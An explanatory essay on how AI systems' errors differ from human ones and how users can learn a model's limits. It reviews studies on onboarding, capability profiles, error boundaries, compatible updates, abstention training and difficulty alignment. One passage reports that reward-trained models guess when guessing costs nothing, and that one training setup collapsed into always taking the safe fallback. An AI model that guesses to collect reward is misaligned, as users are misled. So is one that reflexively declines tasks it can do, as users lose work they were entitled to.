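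This is encouraging but weak evidence. Participants saw the same 20 questions before and after the lesson, and the study had no control group, so practice may account for some of the gain. The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends. Stringham and colleagues first tried crowd workers, but even after the researchers rewrote the instructions, only two of six workers gave responses that showed they understood the task.

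Rules written in words helped people anticipate the model's failures in some subjects and hurt in others. Accuracy rose from 60% to 92% in elementary mathematics, which the rules mentioned. It fell from 64% to 12% in moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% in machine learning, apparently because people applied the rules to questions they didn't fit. Contrasting examples on either side of a limit might prevent this, but the study didn't test them.

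A more basic difficulty is that some errors don't fall into teachable groups. Stringham and colleagues judged each group of questions by its coverage, which is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the group, and its error ratio, which is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. They considered a group worth teaching if its error ratio was 0.5 or more, which means the model is wrong at least one time in three. They sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the curriculum standard each one tests. GPT-3.5 had five groups worth teaching, which covered 37.6% of its errors, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, had one, which covered 11.2%.

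A user could quickly learn GPT-4o's one teachable weakness and still be unprepared for almost nine-tenths of its mistakes on these problems. Better ways of grouping the problems might reveal more patterns, and GPT-4o makes fewer mistakes than weaker models. But if this trend holds, teaching users about a model's weaknesses will work best for mediocre models, and users of the best models will have little to learn except that rare errors can occur on any problem.

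Teaching people how AI works in general doesn't require finding each model's weak spots. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026), students trained a small language model. The share who attributed a model's wrong answers to its training data rose from 13% to 38%, and fewer described the model as an intelligent agent. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a trial with 274 people, those who played the part of a language model in training reported higher AI literacy than a control group (55.2 against 51.4). Such lessons directly challenge the idea that AI is humanlike, but students who learn that errors come from gaps in the training data still don't know where those gaps are.

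General warnings reach everyone who opens an AI product. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested them on people looking for health information. The warnings lowered trust in language models by 0.45 standard deviations but didn't make people more confident about when to rely on one, except for those who already scored well on a test of AI literacy. A generic warning can't raise trust in some places and lower it in others, as a good lesson about limits should.

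Mueller's remaining option, changing the interaction, has a similar weakness if it relies on the model to explain itself. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Users who become much more confident without predicting the model much better may be worse off.

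### What chess and Go players learned

All these lessons were short, and most of the learners had little at stake. Professional players of chess and Go have had years to study computer programs that don't play like people, and their livelihoods depend on it.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched its internal workings for ideas missing from human play. They kept only ideas that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples, reasoning that a person might be able to learn them too. Four grandmasters tried to solve positions based on these ideas, studied the moves AlphaZero would have chosen, and then tried new positions. All four improved. The study is tiny, but they were among the strongest players in the world, and they were taught through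 examples with no verbal explanation.

In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of his generation, and strong programs soon became available for training. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses such a program to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose markedly after 2016. Players also tried new moves more often, and these were better than the new moves played before. The timing is consistent with players learning from the programs, though a historical comparison can't rule out every other cause.

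These players learned new ideas about the game from programs, which is different from learning where the programs fail. They also had unusually good conditions for learning, because a game has a clear result and a program can analyse any position on request. An office worker who relies on a wrong summary may never find out that it was wrong. Chess and Go still show that people can absorb knowledge that no person had, and a program trained to play like a grandmaster would have provided less of it.

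### Capability profiles as teaching material

A model's limits have to be measured before they can be taught. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes both tasks and models on the same 18 scales. Most of the scales are cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, or fields of knowledge. Two cover other sources of difficulty, such as how unusual a question is. A language model uses a written rubric to rate how much each question demands on each scale, from 0 to 5 or more. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

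Suppose that a model's abilities on four of the scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. Someone who saw only the averages would have predicted success, because the model's average ability is 2.25 and the task's average demand is 1.25.

Zhou and colleagues applied the method to 15 models and 16,108 questions. For each model, they trained a simple statistical predictor to forecast success on each question from its demand ratings and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. They measured the predictor's AUC, which is how often it ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong. The AUC was 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. Using a model's average score as the forecast for every question gives an AUC of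 0.5, the same as chance.

These forecasts are useful but far from certain, and they are weakest where users most need help. The drop on new benchmarks came mostly from reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. *ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of the method of the same name, reports about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That matches GPT-4o's score of 0.88 on familiar tasks, but the score measures how well the method ranks questions from easy to hard, not the share of its forecasts that prove correct. The two can differ widely. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, so a forecaster who always predicted success would be right 84% of the time without being able to tell an easy question from a hard one.

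The results suggest a lesson that is easier to remember than 18 scales and a statistical predictor. On each scale, models generally succeed less often as tasks become more demanding. Users could therefore judge an AI system's abilities as they already judge people's, provided they think of it as having many separate abilities, some far above and some far below what its best work suggests. Some findings also apply to whole families of models. Knowledge depends mostly on a model's size, while step-by-step reasoning helps even small models with logic and mathematics. A user who switches to a smaller reasoning model should therefore check its facts more carefully than its arithmetic.

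In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) adapt the method for employers. They profiled six Google and OpenAI models on eight groups of abilities, then asked 410 employees which abilities mattered most in their work. They combined the two to give each model a suitability score for activities such as checking, researching or building rapport. Employees are poor judges of what an unfamiliar AI system can do, but they know what their own work requires, and those requirements change more slowly than the technology.

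The suitability scores can rank candidates for a trial but can't predict how often a system will succeed. Prunty and colleagues call them "comparative rather than calibrated" because the employees rated how important an ability was, not how much of it a task requires. The researchers checked their statistics on 20 simulated systems with known abilities and recovered the shape of the profiles well (a correlation of 0.92), but they haven't tested the scores against real work.

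### Who would have to learn, and how often

Developers release new models every few months, so a lesson about one model may soon be wrong. One reply is that measurement can keep up, because the methods of Zhou and colleagues and of Prunty and colleagues are largely automated, and researchers can give each new model the same set of questions. Stringham and colleagues also say that the search for failure patterns has to be automated. In their tests, asking GPT-4o to describe what a model's errors had in common came close to recovering known patterns, while the algorithm from the 2023 onboarding study did worse.

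A profile's general shape may also outlast any one model. The six models that Prunty and colleagues tested differed in overall level, but all were strongest in factual memory, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning and in reasoning about objects and causes. A lesson based on that pattern would have applied to all six. But some of the resemblance may come from the rubrics, because a demand rated 4 on one ability may not be as hard to meet as a demand rated 4 on another.

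How well AI models perform changes faster than their pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro was far ahead of the other five models in planning, where a lesson based on an older model would have told users to be careful. When a model improves, an outdated lesson mostly makes people too cautious, which wastes some of the model's ability but does little harm. An outdated lesson becomes dangerous if a new version fails at something the old one did well, so developers might try to preserve the limits users have learned.

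Reaching enough people is a harder problem. More than a billion people use AI, and most of them will never take a course. Participants in Stringham's study needed up to 75 minutes for one lesson and two short tests on one model. Even one hour for each of a billion users would add up to a year of full-time work for 500,000 people, and users might have to start again when a new model comes out.

Teaching everyone may not be necessary, though. In a company or hospital, a few people decide which tasks to give to an AI system, and if they understand its profile, their colleagues don't all have to. Schools can teach the more durable lessons. Products could also show users a relevant failure when they attempt a similar task, but the evidence on this is discouraging so far. In the exam-question study, people took about six seconds longer per question when advice was displayed beside it, and their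 accuracy was five points lower than with no advice, although that drop could have been due to chance.

The hardest people to teach are those who use a chatbot alone, for whatever comes up, with no employer to choose their tasks. Some of them couldn't act on the lesson anyway. Stringham and colleagues call it an open challenge to help users who realize they shouldn't rely on the model but can't do the task themselves. A person who can't afford a lawyer gains little from learning that a chatbot is unreliable on tenancy law, unless they also learn where else to get help.

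## The case for making failures easy to learn without making them humanlike

A pocket calculator can multiply eight-digit numbers instantly but can't read a sentence. No person has a competence profile like that, yet people rely on calculators without hesitation because they know what to expect. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, use this example to distinguish being predictable from being humanlike. If users mainly need to know where a system will fail, making it humanlike is only one way to help them. Developers could also make the failures follow a simple rule, keep that rule stable across updates, or train the system to warn users when it is likely to fail. Like making the system humanlike, these options involve changing it, but they aim to leave users with less to learn.

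### How much people mind strange failures

Anthis and colleagues tested whether people avoid a tool that fails at easy tasks. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams from written prompts. The simplest diagram had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes and a fork. The researchers planted one, three or five errors in either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Before each attempt, participants guessed whether the tool would succeed, and earned ten cents for each correct guess.

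Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the prompts themselves. A successful diagram earned them 50 cents. After each bid, the computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. The best strategy under this rule is to bid what the chance is worth, so someone who expects to succeed 60% of the time should bid 30 cents. Bidding more risks overpaying, and bidding less risks missing a price below 30 cents. The bids therefore measure how far people would rely on the tool with their own money at stake.

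More errors lowered the bids, from an average of $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. People who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid $0.23, and those who had seen them on hard diagrams bid $0.25. This difference was not significant (p = 0.16) and was smaller than Anthis and colleagues had predicted. In surveys before and after the tasks, however, expectations of how useful AI would be shifted less favourably among those who had seen errors on easy diagrams (p = 0.036).

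The result doesn't show that people are indifferent to jaggedness. The researchers designed the study to detect a difference of about five cents, and the data are compatible with a true difference of three or four, which is more than half the gap between one error and five. Averages could also hide what people learned. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams should have bid less on those and more on complex ones, and the changes could cancel out.

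Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, though, those who saw five errors bid less if the errors were on easy diagrams. In that condition, they also bid nine cents less than people who follow AI closely. Anthis and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating. If it holds, a humanlike order of difficulty matters most for newcomers, who have little else to base their judgment on.

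### Fit and clarity

Anthis and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing alignment, which is how well a system's limits fit a user's prior expectations, from clarity, which is how certain the user is about what the system can do. Alignment makes clarity easier to reach, because a user whose expectations are roughly right can generalize from a few observations. But users can also reach clarity through long experience, or because the pattern of failure is easy to notice.

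In the diagram experiment, the two patterns differed in fit but probably not much in clarity. Participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of complexity, so the errors came in a run at the beginning or the end. A pattern of failing on simple diagrams is about as easy to notice as a pattern of failing on complex ones. This would explain why the bids were so similar, but the experiment didn't vary clarity, so it can't confirm this. Anthis and colleagues propose a follow-up in which the errors depend on something inconspicuous, such as unusual characters in the labels, or occur at random. They expect an unclear pattern to reduce reliance more than an unexpected one.

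Clarity in this sense is a feeling of certainty. After a few good answers, a user may wrongly feel sure that a chatbot knows tax law. Clarity improves decisions only if the user's beliefs are also accurate.

### What it is worth to know where a system works

Gans uses an economic model to put a value on clear, accurate information about where an AI fails. The model represents tasks as points on a line. The AI has the right answer at some randomly scattered points and estimates the answers in between. Its estimates are least reliable in the middle of a wide gap.

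Gans compares the line to a bridge in which two-metre spans alternate with eight-metre ones. The average span is five metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the span underfoot averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Users likewise meet a system's weak areas more often than they would expect from counting them, because the weak areas are larger. An evaluation that gave every area equal weight would make the system look safer than users find it.

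Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to one metre and four metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer ones. In this model, scaling up an AI system reduces errors everywhere without making its reliability any more even. This assumes that new knowledge is scattered as randomly as the old. A developer who found the widest gaps and filled them first would do better, and Gans treats such regularity as a separate goal from scale.

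The benefit of using the AI on a task is

U = 1 − σ² / q

where σ² is the expected squared error on that task and q is how much error the user can tolerate. A perfect answer is worth 1, and doing without the AI is worth 0. Let R be the user's tolerance divided by the average error. A "blind" user, who can't tell good areas from bad, gains 1 − 1/R on average and should use the AI only if R is at least 1. A "calibrated" user can see σ² for each task and relies on the AI only when the error is tolerable. Gans's formulas give these average benefits:

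| Tolerance relative to average error (R) | Blind user | Calibrated user |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 (does without the AI) | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

At R = 1, the system is worthless to the blind user, but the calibrated user gets about a third of the benefit a perfect system would give. The blind user would gain as much only if the average error fell by about a third. Knowing where the system works can therefore help as much as a considerable improvement in the system. The calibrated user's advantage is largest near the point where a blind user would start using the AI, and it shrinks to 0.05 when the system is already good enough for the stakes.

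No real user sees the exact error on each task, so the right-hand column is an upper limit. Gans also shows that learning a system's reliability from experience is slow when tasks vary in many ways. Users who stop using the system in an area after an early failure learn even less, because they collect no more evidence about that area. These problems give developers a reason to make the limits themselves simpler.

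### Simple and consistent error boundaries

An error boundary divides the inputs a system handles correctly from those it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) expresses it as a function that gives "true" or "false" for each input and the system's output. The user's mental model is a guess at this function, based on the input features the user can see. The paper identifies two properties that make an error boundary easier to learn.

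Parsimony means that a short rule describes the boundary. Suppose a system that advises doctors is wrong about older patients with high blood pressure. A doctor then has to remember one rule with two conditions, age and blood pressure. If the system is also wrong about younger patients with low blood pressure, the doctor has to remember a second such rule.

Stochasticity is how far the errors depart from the rule. With a perfectly consistent boundary, the chance of an error is 100% when the rule applies and 0% when it doesn't. A boundary can also look inconsistent because the user lacks information. If the system uses a test result that the doctor can't see, two patients may look identical to the doctor even though the system is right about only one of them.

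Bansal and colleagues studied both properties in a game about an assembly line. Paid workers judged whether objects were defective, with advice from a simulated AI called Marvin. Accepting good advice earned them four cents, accepting bad advice cost them 16, and computing the answer independently left their pay unchanged, so accepting was worthwhile only if Marvin was right at least 80% of the time. The researchers decided at random which kinds of object were defective, so expertise didn't help and workers could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

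Marvin's errors had nothing to do with what people find difficult, but workers learned them anyway. For one worker, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. The worker first stopped trusting it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and eventually realized that colour didn't matter. The worker made most of their bad decisions in the first 45 rounds.

Workers earned more when one rule described the errors than when it took two, and less when the objects had more features. Their decisions improved with practice when Marvin was wrong 70% or 85% of the time when the rule applied and always right otherwise. When it was wrong 85% of the time when the rule applied and 15% of the time otherwise, the share of good decisions stayed near 50%. This may be partly because workers had little to gain from learning the rule. Even a worker who knew it would have earned an average of only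 one cent for accepting advice when it didn't apply (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16).

The game's results probably overstate people's ability to learn an AI's failures. Each condition had only 25 workers. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless participants, but this may also have removed some who tried and failed. The game's coloured shapes also had only a few features, while requests to a chatbot can differ in thousands of ways. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few other experiments compare patterns of AI error.

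Still, a less accurate system could be the better choice under the game's payments. Suppose two systems each judge 100 objects. One judges 90 correctly, and its errors are scattered at random. The other judges 80 correctly, and all its errors are on small circles.

| System | User accepts all advice | User has learned any pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, scattered errors | 200 cents | 200 cents |
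| 80% accurate, errors only on small circles | 0 cents | 320 cents |

The less accurate system earns 60% more once the user knows its weakness, but nothing before that. Bansal and colleagues advise developers to weigh a system's accuracy against the mistakes people will make when using it, and to accept a small loss of accuracy if the user and system perform better together.

### Updates that preserve what users have learned

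Users put effort into learning where a system fails, and an update can make that knowledge outdated even when it improves accuracy. Suppose the developer of the less accurate system raises its accuracy from 80% to 90%. The new version is right about 18 of the 20 small circles but makes eight errors on other objects. Users who still reject its advice on small circles gain nothing from the improvement there, and they now accept eight wrong answers elsewhere. Their earnings fall from 320 cents to 160.

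Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, measure this problem by the compatibility of the new version, h₂, with the old one, h₁:

compatibility = (cases that both h₁ and h₂ get right) / (cases that h₁ gets right)

In the example, the old version was right about 80 objects and the new one is still right about 72 of them, so compatibility is 90%. Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary training methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. In their experiments with people, a more accurate but incompatible update could make the team perform worse.

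Their remedy is to change what the new version learns to minimize. Training normally minimizes a loss, L, which measures how wrong the model's answers are. They add a penalty for new errors:

total loss = L(all cases) + λ · L(cases that h₁ got right)

During training, a mistake on a case the old version handled correctly counts 1 + λ times as much as any other mistake. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training, and raising it gives more protection to what users have learned. The penalty doesn't discourage correcting old errors, because those corrections leave users too cautious but don't mislead them. Bansal and colleagues report that developers can use λ to choose between compatibility and accuracy, and that some updates were more compatible while remaining accurate.

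The method is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a program that sorts cases into categories, because developers can compare two versions of a chatbot only on questions they have collected and can grade. The penalty may therefore not protect what users have learned from their own questions. But developers could measure compatibility on the tests they already run and publish it with each release, so that users would at least know how much of their experience still applies.

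### Training models to stop when they are likely to fail

If a system's limits are too complicated for anyone to memorize, the system could point them out as users reach them. If these warnings were reliable, users would not need to learn in advance where the system fails.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outcomes, often works against this. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the model loses nothing by guessing. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error, and a value c between 0 and 1 for a safe fallback such as "I don't know". A model that succeeds with probability p gets an average reward of p from trying and c from falling back, so it should try only if p is greater than c. Setting c to 0.8 gives the same threshold as the assembly-line game.

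The rewards alone weren't enough. In a maze with an easily reached safe square, two standard training methods with c at 0.4 soon produced a model that always went to the safe square and never solved the maze. These methods adjust a model by comparing its own attempts. Once almost every attempt ends in a fallback, successes are too rare to pull it back. Arora and colleagues therefore train the model to maximize

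(1 − c) · log P(success) + c · log P(no error)

The logarithm falls steeply as a probability approaches zero. So when successes become rare, each one has a large effect on training, and the model keeps learning to solve the task.

The researchers tested the method on a small language model with four billion parameters, using problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. A sentence in the prompt set how cautious the model should be. At the most cautious setting, wrong answers fell from 79.1% of problems to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points, so nearly all the answers the model withheld would have been wrong.

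That greatly reduces the number of errors a user has to catch. But the model could solve at most about a fifth of these problems to begin with, and the figures imply that at least a third of the answers it still gave at the cautious setting were wrong. A user who assumed the model was confident and correct whenever it answered would often be misled.

Although Arora and colleagues trained the model only on mathematics, it also learned to decline unanswerable questions in fields such as history and medicine. At the most cautious setting, its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and unnecessary refusals, was 0.677, compared with 0.590 for a standard chat model of the same size. In Minesweeper, rewarding safe play raised the share of boards the model completed from 67.4% to 77.4% and reduced the share in which it hit a mine from 17.0% to 6.0%. Arora and colleagues suggest that safer moves left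 it in positions that were easier to win.

They haven't tested the method on coding agents or other long tasks, where a fallback is also harder to define. An agent that stops halfway through reorganizing a database may leave it in a worse state than if the agent had never started.

### Reading a model's chances from its internal activity

A model's internal activity can contain information about its chances of answering correctly that never appears in its answers. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of language models just before the models began to answer. Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The researchers trained simple linear predictors, called probes, to forecast from these numbers whether the answer would be right.

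One set of about 4,000 competition problems came with difficulty scores based on students' results, which let the researchers compare what is hard for people and for models. The probes' estimates matched human difficulty closely, with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, and the model's own success rate less closely, at 0.40 to 0.64. But the probes' estimates of the model's own difficulty predicted failures better than the human scores did for the model the researchers studied most closely. A warning based on a model's internal activity can therefore be a better guide to its failures than the human order of difficulty, though it is far from perfect.

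Visible effort is a poor guide to whether the model will fail. The model wrote longer chains of reasoning on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. A user who took a long pause as a sign of trouble would often doubt correct answers.

The warnings also became less reliable as the model improved. When Lugoloobi and colleagues let GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, reason for longer, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. A more complex probe raised the AUC to 0.76, so much of the information was still there but harder to extract. Similarly, Stringham and colleagues found fewer teachable patterns in GPT-4o's errors than in GPT-3.5's.

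A developer can use these forecasts without showing them to anyone. Lugoloobi and colleagues built a router that sends each question to the model with the best balance of predicted success and cost. On one mathematics benchmark, it matched the accuracy of the best single model at about 70% lower cost. Users wouldn't need to know where each model fails, as long as one of the others can do the task. But the method requires a separate probe for each model, and the researchers didn't test whether probes trained on mathematics work on other subjects.

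### When models misjudge a task

Asking a model how hard a task is gives a much less useful signal. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems to 38 language models. In a separate request, the models rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. The correlation between these ratings and accuracy was only −0.185, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse relationship.

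| Model's own difficulty rating | Accuracy on original problems | Accuracy with irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 66.6% | 49.0% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38.1% | 32.0% |

The models could identify the hardest problems, but a low difficulty rating was a poor predictor of success. The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy most on problems the models had rated easy, which are also the ones a busy user is least likely to check. Part of this pattern arises because the models had never solved many of the problems they rated hardest, so accuracy on those couldn't fall. The models also rated the altered problems slightly easier than the originals, by 0.18 points, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

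The wrong answers were also hard to recognize as wrong. When asked to explain their answers, the models gave final answers that followed from their stated reasoning 84.6% of the time with the irrelevant passage and 85.9% without it. They were also about as likely to repeat the same answer when asked again, with or without the passage, so Schneier and Sanders's suggestion to repeat a question in different words might miss many of these errors.

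These results are evidence against relying on a model's rating of a task's difficulty, but weaker evidence against confidence signals in general. Akimitsu asked the model how difficult each problem was, not how likely it was to answer correctly. The ratings may partly reflect how hard the problems are for people, since Lugoloobi and colleagues found that human difficulty was easier to read from models' activations than the models' own chances of success. Arora and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by training a model to act on its own chance of success.

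### Getting the signal to the user

A good internal signal is useful only if it affects what people believe. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measures two gaps between a model's signal and people's beliefs. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence, measured by the probability it assigns to them. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model is 90% confident in one answer and 50% in another, but explains both so fluently that a reader is 85% confident in each. The reader is too confident on average and can't tell which answer to check.

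In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who read the models' default explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people's confidence matched the answers' accuracy more closely. This improvement is easy to make because it changes neither what the model can do nor what users have to study.

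But better wording can't correct a model's misplaced confidence. If an irrelevant passage causes an error without lowering the model's confidence, an explanation that accurately conveys that confidence will mislead the reader. If the errors are also too scattered to learn, users can only judge a task by how hard it would be for a person. In those cases, a system that failed where people fail would still have an advantage.

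## How far AI profiles depart from the human one, and whether the gap is closing

All three remedies take work, and much of it would be unnecessary if AI systems became more humanlike simply by improving. Whether they do depends on the part of the competence profile. Researchers have compared where models fail with how difficult people find the tasks, checked whether models and people get the same items wrong, and studied how skills correlate across models.

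### Failures and human difficulty

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that progress doesn't close the gap. It predates the study with 18 ability scales. The researchers tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023, on addition, anagrams, geography and science questions, and office tasks such as rearranging a conference timetable. They rated each item's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on a survey of how likely people thought an average person would be to fail it.

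Their measure of difficulty concordance is stricter than a correlation. Suppose two models have these success rates:

| Human difficulty | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Model B | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% |

Models A and B both average 60% success. Model B's success falls steadily as difficulty rises, so its rank correlation with difficulty is perfect. But a user can fully trust only Model A, and only on tasks up to the middle difficulty level, after which its success drops sharply. Zhou and colleagues measured how closely a model's success follows a single sharp drop like this.

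Nearly all the models did worse on items that people find harder, so difficulty for humans was a useful guide to failure. But with a few exceptions, such as GPT-4's results on science questions up to medium difficulty, no level was easy enough that users could safely stop checking the answers. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might fail at "Add 3913 and 92" and then succeed when the user typed "3913 + 92 =". GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on items of medium or high difficulty.

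When a model improves more on hard items than on easy ones, its errors can become rarer but more surprising. Suppose a model fails 5% of easy items and 60% of hard ones, and its successor fails 4% and 10%. On a test with equal numbers of each, the error rate falls from 32.5% to 7%, but the share of errors made on easy items rises from 8% to 29%.

The newer models also gave up less often. Early models often produced text that was obviously not an answer, while later ones gave plausible wrong answers that people checking them often accepted. All of these models are now several generations old, and Zhou and colleagues included none that used tools or sophisticated reasoning methods.

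Later models have been slightly closer to the human order of difficulty on some tasks. In the New York Times Spelling Bee, players use seven given letters to make words of at least four letters, all containing one particular letter. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-mini and five open Qwen3 models on 58 of these puzzles, in 39 configurations that differed in how much reasoning or output they allowed. It measured how hard each word was for humans using results from 10,000 players per puzzle.

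The correlation between how hard a word was for people and how often a model missed it ranged from 0.28 to 0.42. Four of the Qwen models scored between 0.28 and 0.30, although the largest had eight times as many parameters as the smallest. Claude Haiku and GPT-5-mini, which found far more words, reached 0.42 and 0.41. Size alone made no difference, but the model families that found more words were also somewhat more humanlike.

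The models missed some words that most players found. Players found "data" 91% of the time, but the models found it only 6% of the time. The weaker Qwen models made up 30 of the 39 configurations, but their misses alone can't account for the gap. The word appeared in five puzzles, which gives 195 attempts and about 183 misses. Even if the Qwen models missed it in all 150 of their attempts, the Claude and GPT models must have missed it in at least 33 of their 45. Tuck and Verma suspect that models overlook words with unusual spelling patterns, such as repeated letters, but they haven't tested this. Players could use hints, so some words may look easier for people than they are.

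School and professional exams show a different mismatch. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on questions from a US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test and the SAT, a US college admission test. Each question had a difficulty rating based on real students' results. The researchers treated the models as a class of students and used the ability model's formula to estimate how hard each question was for them.

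| Exam | Correlation with human difficulty | All questions: solved by 90% of models | Hardest third for students: solved by 90% of models | Easiest third for students: failed by most models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| English reading | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% | 1.3% |

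The last column shows that hardly any of the questions students found easy were answered wrongly by most of the models, so the models were less jagged than the low correlations suggest. The correlations are low largely because the models also solved so many questions that students find hard. In medicine, the models did almost as well on the hardest third of the questions as on the whole exam, which left little variation for any measure of difficulty to predict. Someone who assumed that these models could answer whatever students find easy would therefore usually have been right, but would have been too cautious in also expecting them to fail where students fail. The last column does not count errors that only a few of the models made.

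Li and colleagues also asked the models to estimate how hard each question was for students. Even when the models were given the correct answer, their estimates had an average correlation of only 0.28 with the real ratings. GPT-5 scored 0.34, below the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44. The models also couldn't imitate weaker students. When the researchers told GPT-5 to answer as a student with a poor grasp of the subject, its SAT mathematics score fell only from 92.4% to 91.4%. A developer therefore can't get a humanlike profile with a plain instruction alone. The researchers didn't try giving the models examples of real students' mistakes.

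### Agreement on individual items

A correlation with difficulty compares a model with the average of many people. Error consistency compares two observers item by item, to see whether they get the same ones wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced the measure for image recognition in *Beyond accuracy*, which shares its main title with the study of the assembly-line game. Simply counting agreements would reward accuracy, because two observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on about 90% of items even if their errors are unrelated. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

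κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 1 means the two observers fail on exactly the same items, and 0 means their errors overlap no more than expected by chance.

Suppose a person recognizes 80 of 100 pictures and a model recognizes 90. If their errors were independent, both would be expected to be right on 72 (0.8 × 0.9) and both wrong on 2 (0.2 × 0.1), so the expected agreement is 0.74. If 6 of the model's 10 errors are on pictures the person also missed, both are wrong on 6 and both are right on 76, so the observed agreement is 0.82. That gives a κ of (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or 0.31.

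| Model's errors | Errors shared with the person | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.15 |

The bottom row shows a weakness of the measure. This model makes only two errors, both on pictures the person missed, so its failures are as humanlike as they could be. Yet κ is only 0.15, because the model recognizes 18 pictures that the person doesn't. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) shows that κ approaches zero as a model's accuracy approaches 100%. When a system is far better than people, a low κ is therefore weak evidence that its failures are strange. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out that the measure also ignores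 what the wrong answer was, so mistaking a bear for a dog counts the same as mistaking it for an oven.

On a standard set of distorted pictures, which people saw for a fifth of a second, the average κ between people is 0.43. Compared with people, two very large image classifiers, ViT-22B and OpenCLIP, scored 0.26 and 0.28, and the image generator Imagen scored 0.31. Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, and Wolff and colleagues found that this explains its higher score more simply than its having learned to generate pictures. When they blurred the pictures before giving them to OpenCLIP, its κ rose to 0.37 without any retraining, and its accuracy fell from 78% to people's level of 72%. Part of the gap had come from fine detail that the model could use and people couldn't see at a glance. *LAION-C* (2025), which used other distortions, reports κ between models and people ranging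 from 0.15 to 0.45.

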